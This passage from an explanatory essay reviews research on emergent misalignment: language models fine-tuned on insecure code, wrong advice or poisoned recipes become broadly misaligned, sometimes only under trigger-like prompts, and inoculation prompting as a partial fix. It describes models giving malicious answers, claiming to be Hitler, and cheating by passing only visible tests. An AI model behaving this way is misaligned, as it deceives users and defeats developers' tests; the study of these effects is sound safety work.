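Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in their tests. The second is especially informative because it changed only the apparent reason for writing the code.

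Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, offer an explanation that resembles the mixture of authors in Maya's team. Before fine-tuning, a model can write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Malicious writers are more likely to hide flaws in code, so training on such code makes the model write more like them on every subject. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activations that was strongest on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, though several other patterns also had an effect.

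They got the same broad misalignment from incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not from correct advice. Harmless faults can cause some misalignment too. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found this after training GPT-4.1 to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training it to express popular ones. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless human-written text, although those models had become slightly incoherent.

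### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice and compared them with copies trained on secure code. The table shows how many points worse the models trained on insecure code scored on a ten-point alignment scale.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
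| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others, 4 to 120 billion parameters | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and both were very large. GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein tested separately, scored 2.38 points worse. They conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but other results suggest that small models are susceptible too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen datasets, finds no clear relationship with size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, reckless medical advice affected all 12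 models, though many of the test questions were also about safety and harm. The apparent size threshold may therefore apply mainly to training on insecure code.

The effect also depends on details of the training. When models were trained on insecure code, stopping early avoided it in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early never worked with medical advice, where the misalignment appeared much earlier. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models trained on harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat became significantly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

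Harmful examples can also cause broad misalignment when they are in the prompt rather than the training data. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the same harmful text presented either as demonstrations to continue or as something to read. Presenting it as demonstrations raised the rate of broad misalignment by about 30 percentage points. Unlike the effect of training, the effect of a prompt ends when the user removes the examples.

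### Misalignment that tests miss

Wang and colleagues found it easy to reverse the misalignment in GPT-4o. After just 120 examples of secure code, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can remain and appear only when a request resembles the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. The model seemed almost entirely aligned until the researchers asked for answers in the form of a Python string, and then 22% were misaligned. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary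 chat examples reduced the rate with the Python format to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without that format.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that how badly a model behaves depends strongly on how close a question is to the training data in the model's internal activations. Good behaviour on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that later training has removed the fault.

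### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed demonstrations without teaching it the flaw. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training prompt x, producing x′. SFT then minimises −log π(y | x′), where y is the demonstrated output. Users later prompt the model without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both in general conversation. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often used capitals. When they named the capitals instead, the model mostly dropped the capitals and kept using Spanish.

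They suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, SFT pushes its score up by 0.99. If the instruction raises its probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so there is little left to learn about speaking Spanish. (These probabilities are invented.)

When a model was trained on insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code. A longer instruction describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention the errors did not. Wichers and colleagues reduced unwanted behaviour in four other settings, including the restaurant reviews and the agreeable maths assistant. In another of the four, they trained a model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the visible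 test. With two of their four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

The wording of the instruction matters a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the maths assistant's tendency to agree, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. That strength was a moderate to good guide to how well an instruction would work in four settings, but it was useless with a base model that didn't follow instructions. Inoculation can also weaken what the developer wants to keep. For example, naming Spanish in the instruction made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well.

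A more serious failure is that the trait can come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Most versions trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did this rarely or never. But when a new prompt included that instruction, the rate was nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the claim back, though the results varied widely between training runs.

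*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the trait when they produce internal activations closer to those of the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a variant that marks bad data with a special token: negating the instruction often failed to stop the behaviour. Training a model on its own answers helps in some cases. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, when the training instruction was repeated, such a model gave misaligned answers 12% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on another model's answers. Inoculation makes the unwanted trait much rarer in ordinary use but doesn't reliably remove it.

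### What Maya can do about it

None of these experiments used a handful of personal emails, so applying their lessons to Maya is partly guesswork. The best-supported lesson is to stop training early, which helped in the experiments on unknown facts and insecure code. DITTO already stops its initial SFT early to avoid memorisation.

She should also vary whatever shouldn't matter. In the restaurant experiment, models trained on reviews without the ambiance pattern did better, so there is direct evidence for this, though not from such small sets. Seven emails can't rule out every accident. Suppose half of Maya's emails are short, and that each of 20 irrelevant features also appears in half of them, independently of length and of each other. The chance that at least one feature appears in exactly the short emails is

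1 − (1 − 1/2⁷)²⁰ = 15%

Real features go together more often than that, so she should deliberately choose contrasting examples. One email that refuses a request would help more than an eighth email that agrees to one.

It also helps to state the reason for an unusual choice. The closest test is the control in which users asked for insecure code for a good reason. Giving that reason prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that when they framed questions like the training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. For matters of taste, it may be useful for the model to link a behaviour to the stated reason. If Maya adds "Tom and I talk every day, so keep it short" to the prompt for her example, she wants the model to be brief when a new prompt gives the same reason. No one has tested whether it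 would then write more fully to clients.

Finally, she should test the model on tasks she didn't demonstrate, which is how researchers found emergent misalignment and DITTO's loss of coding ability. She could ask for a condolence note, a refusal and an answer to a factual question, each once in plain words and once in the wording of her training prompts. A few tests will reveal only common faults. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 0.41% of answers, she would need about 730 answers, so she would have to use another model to screen them.
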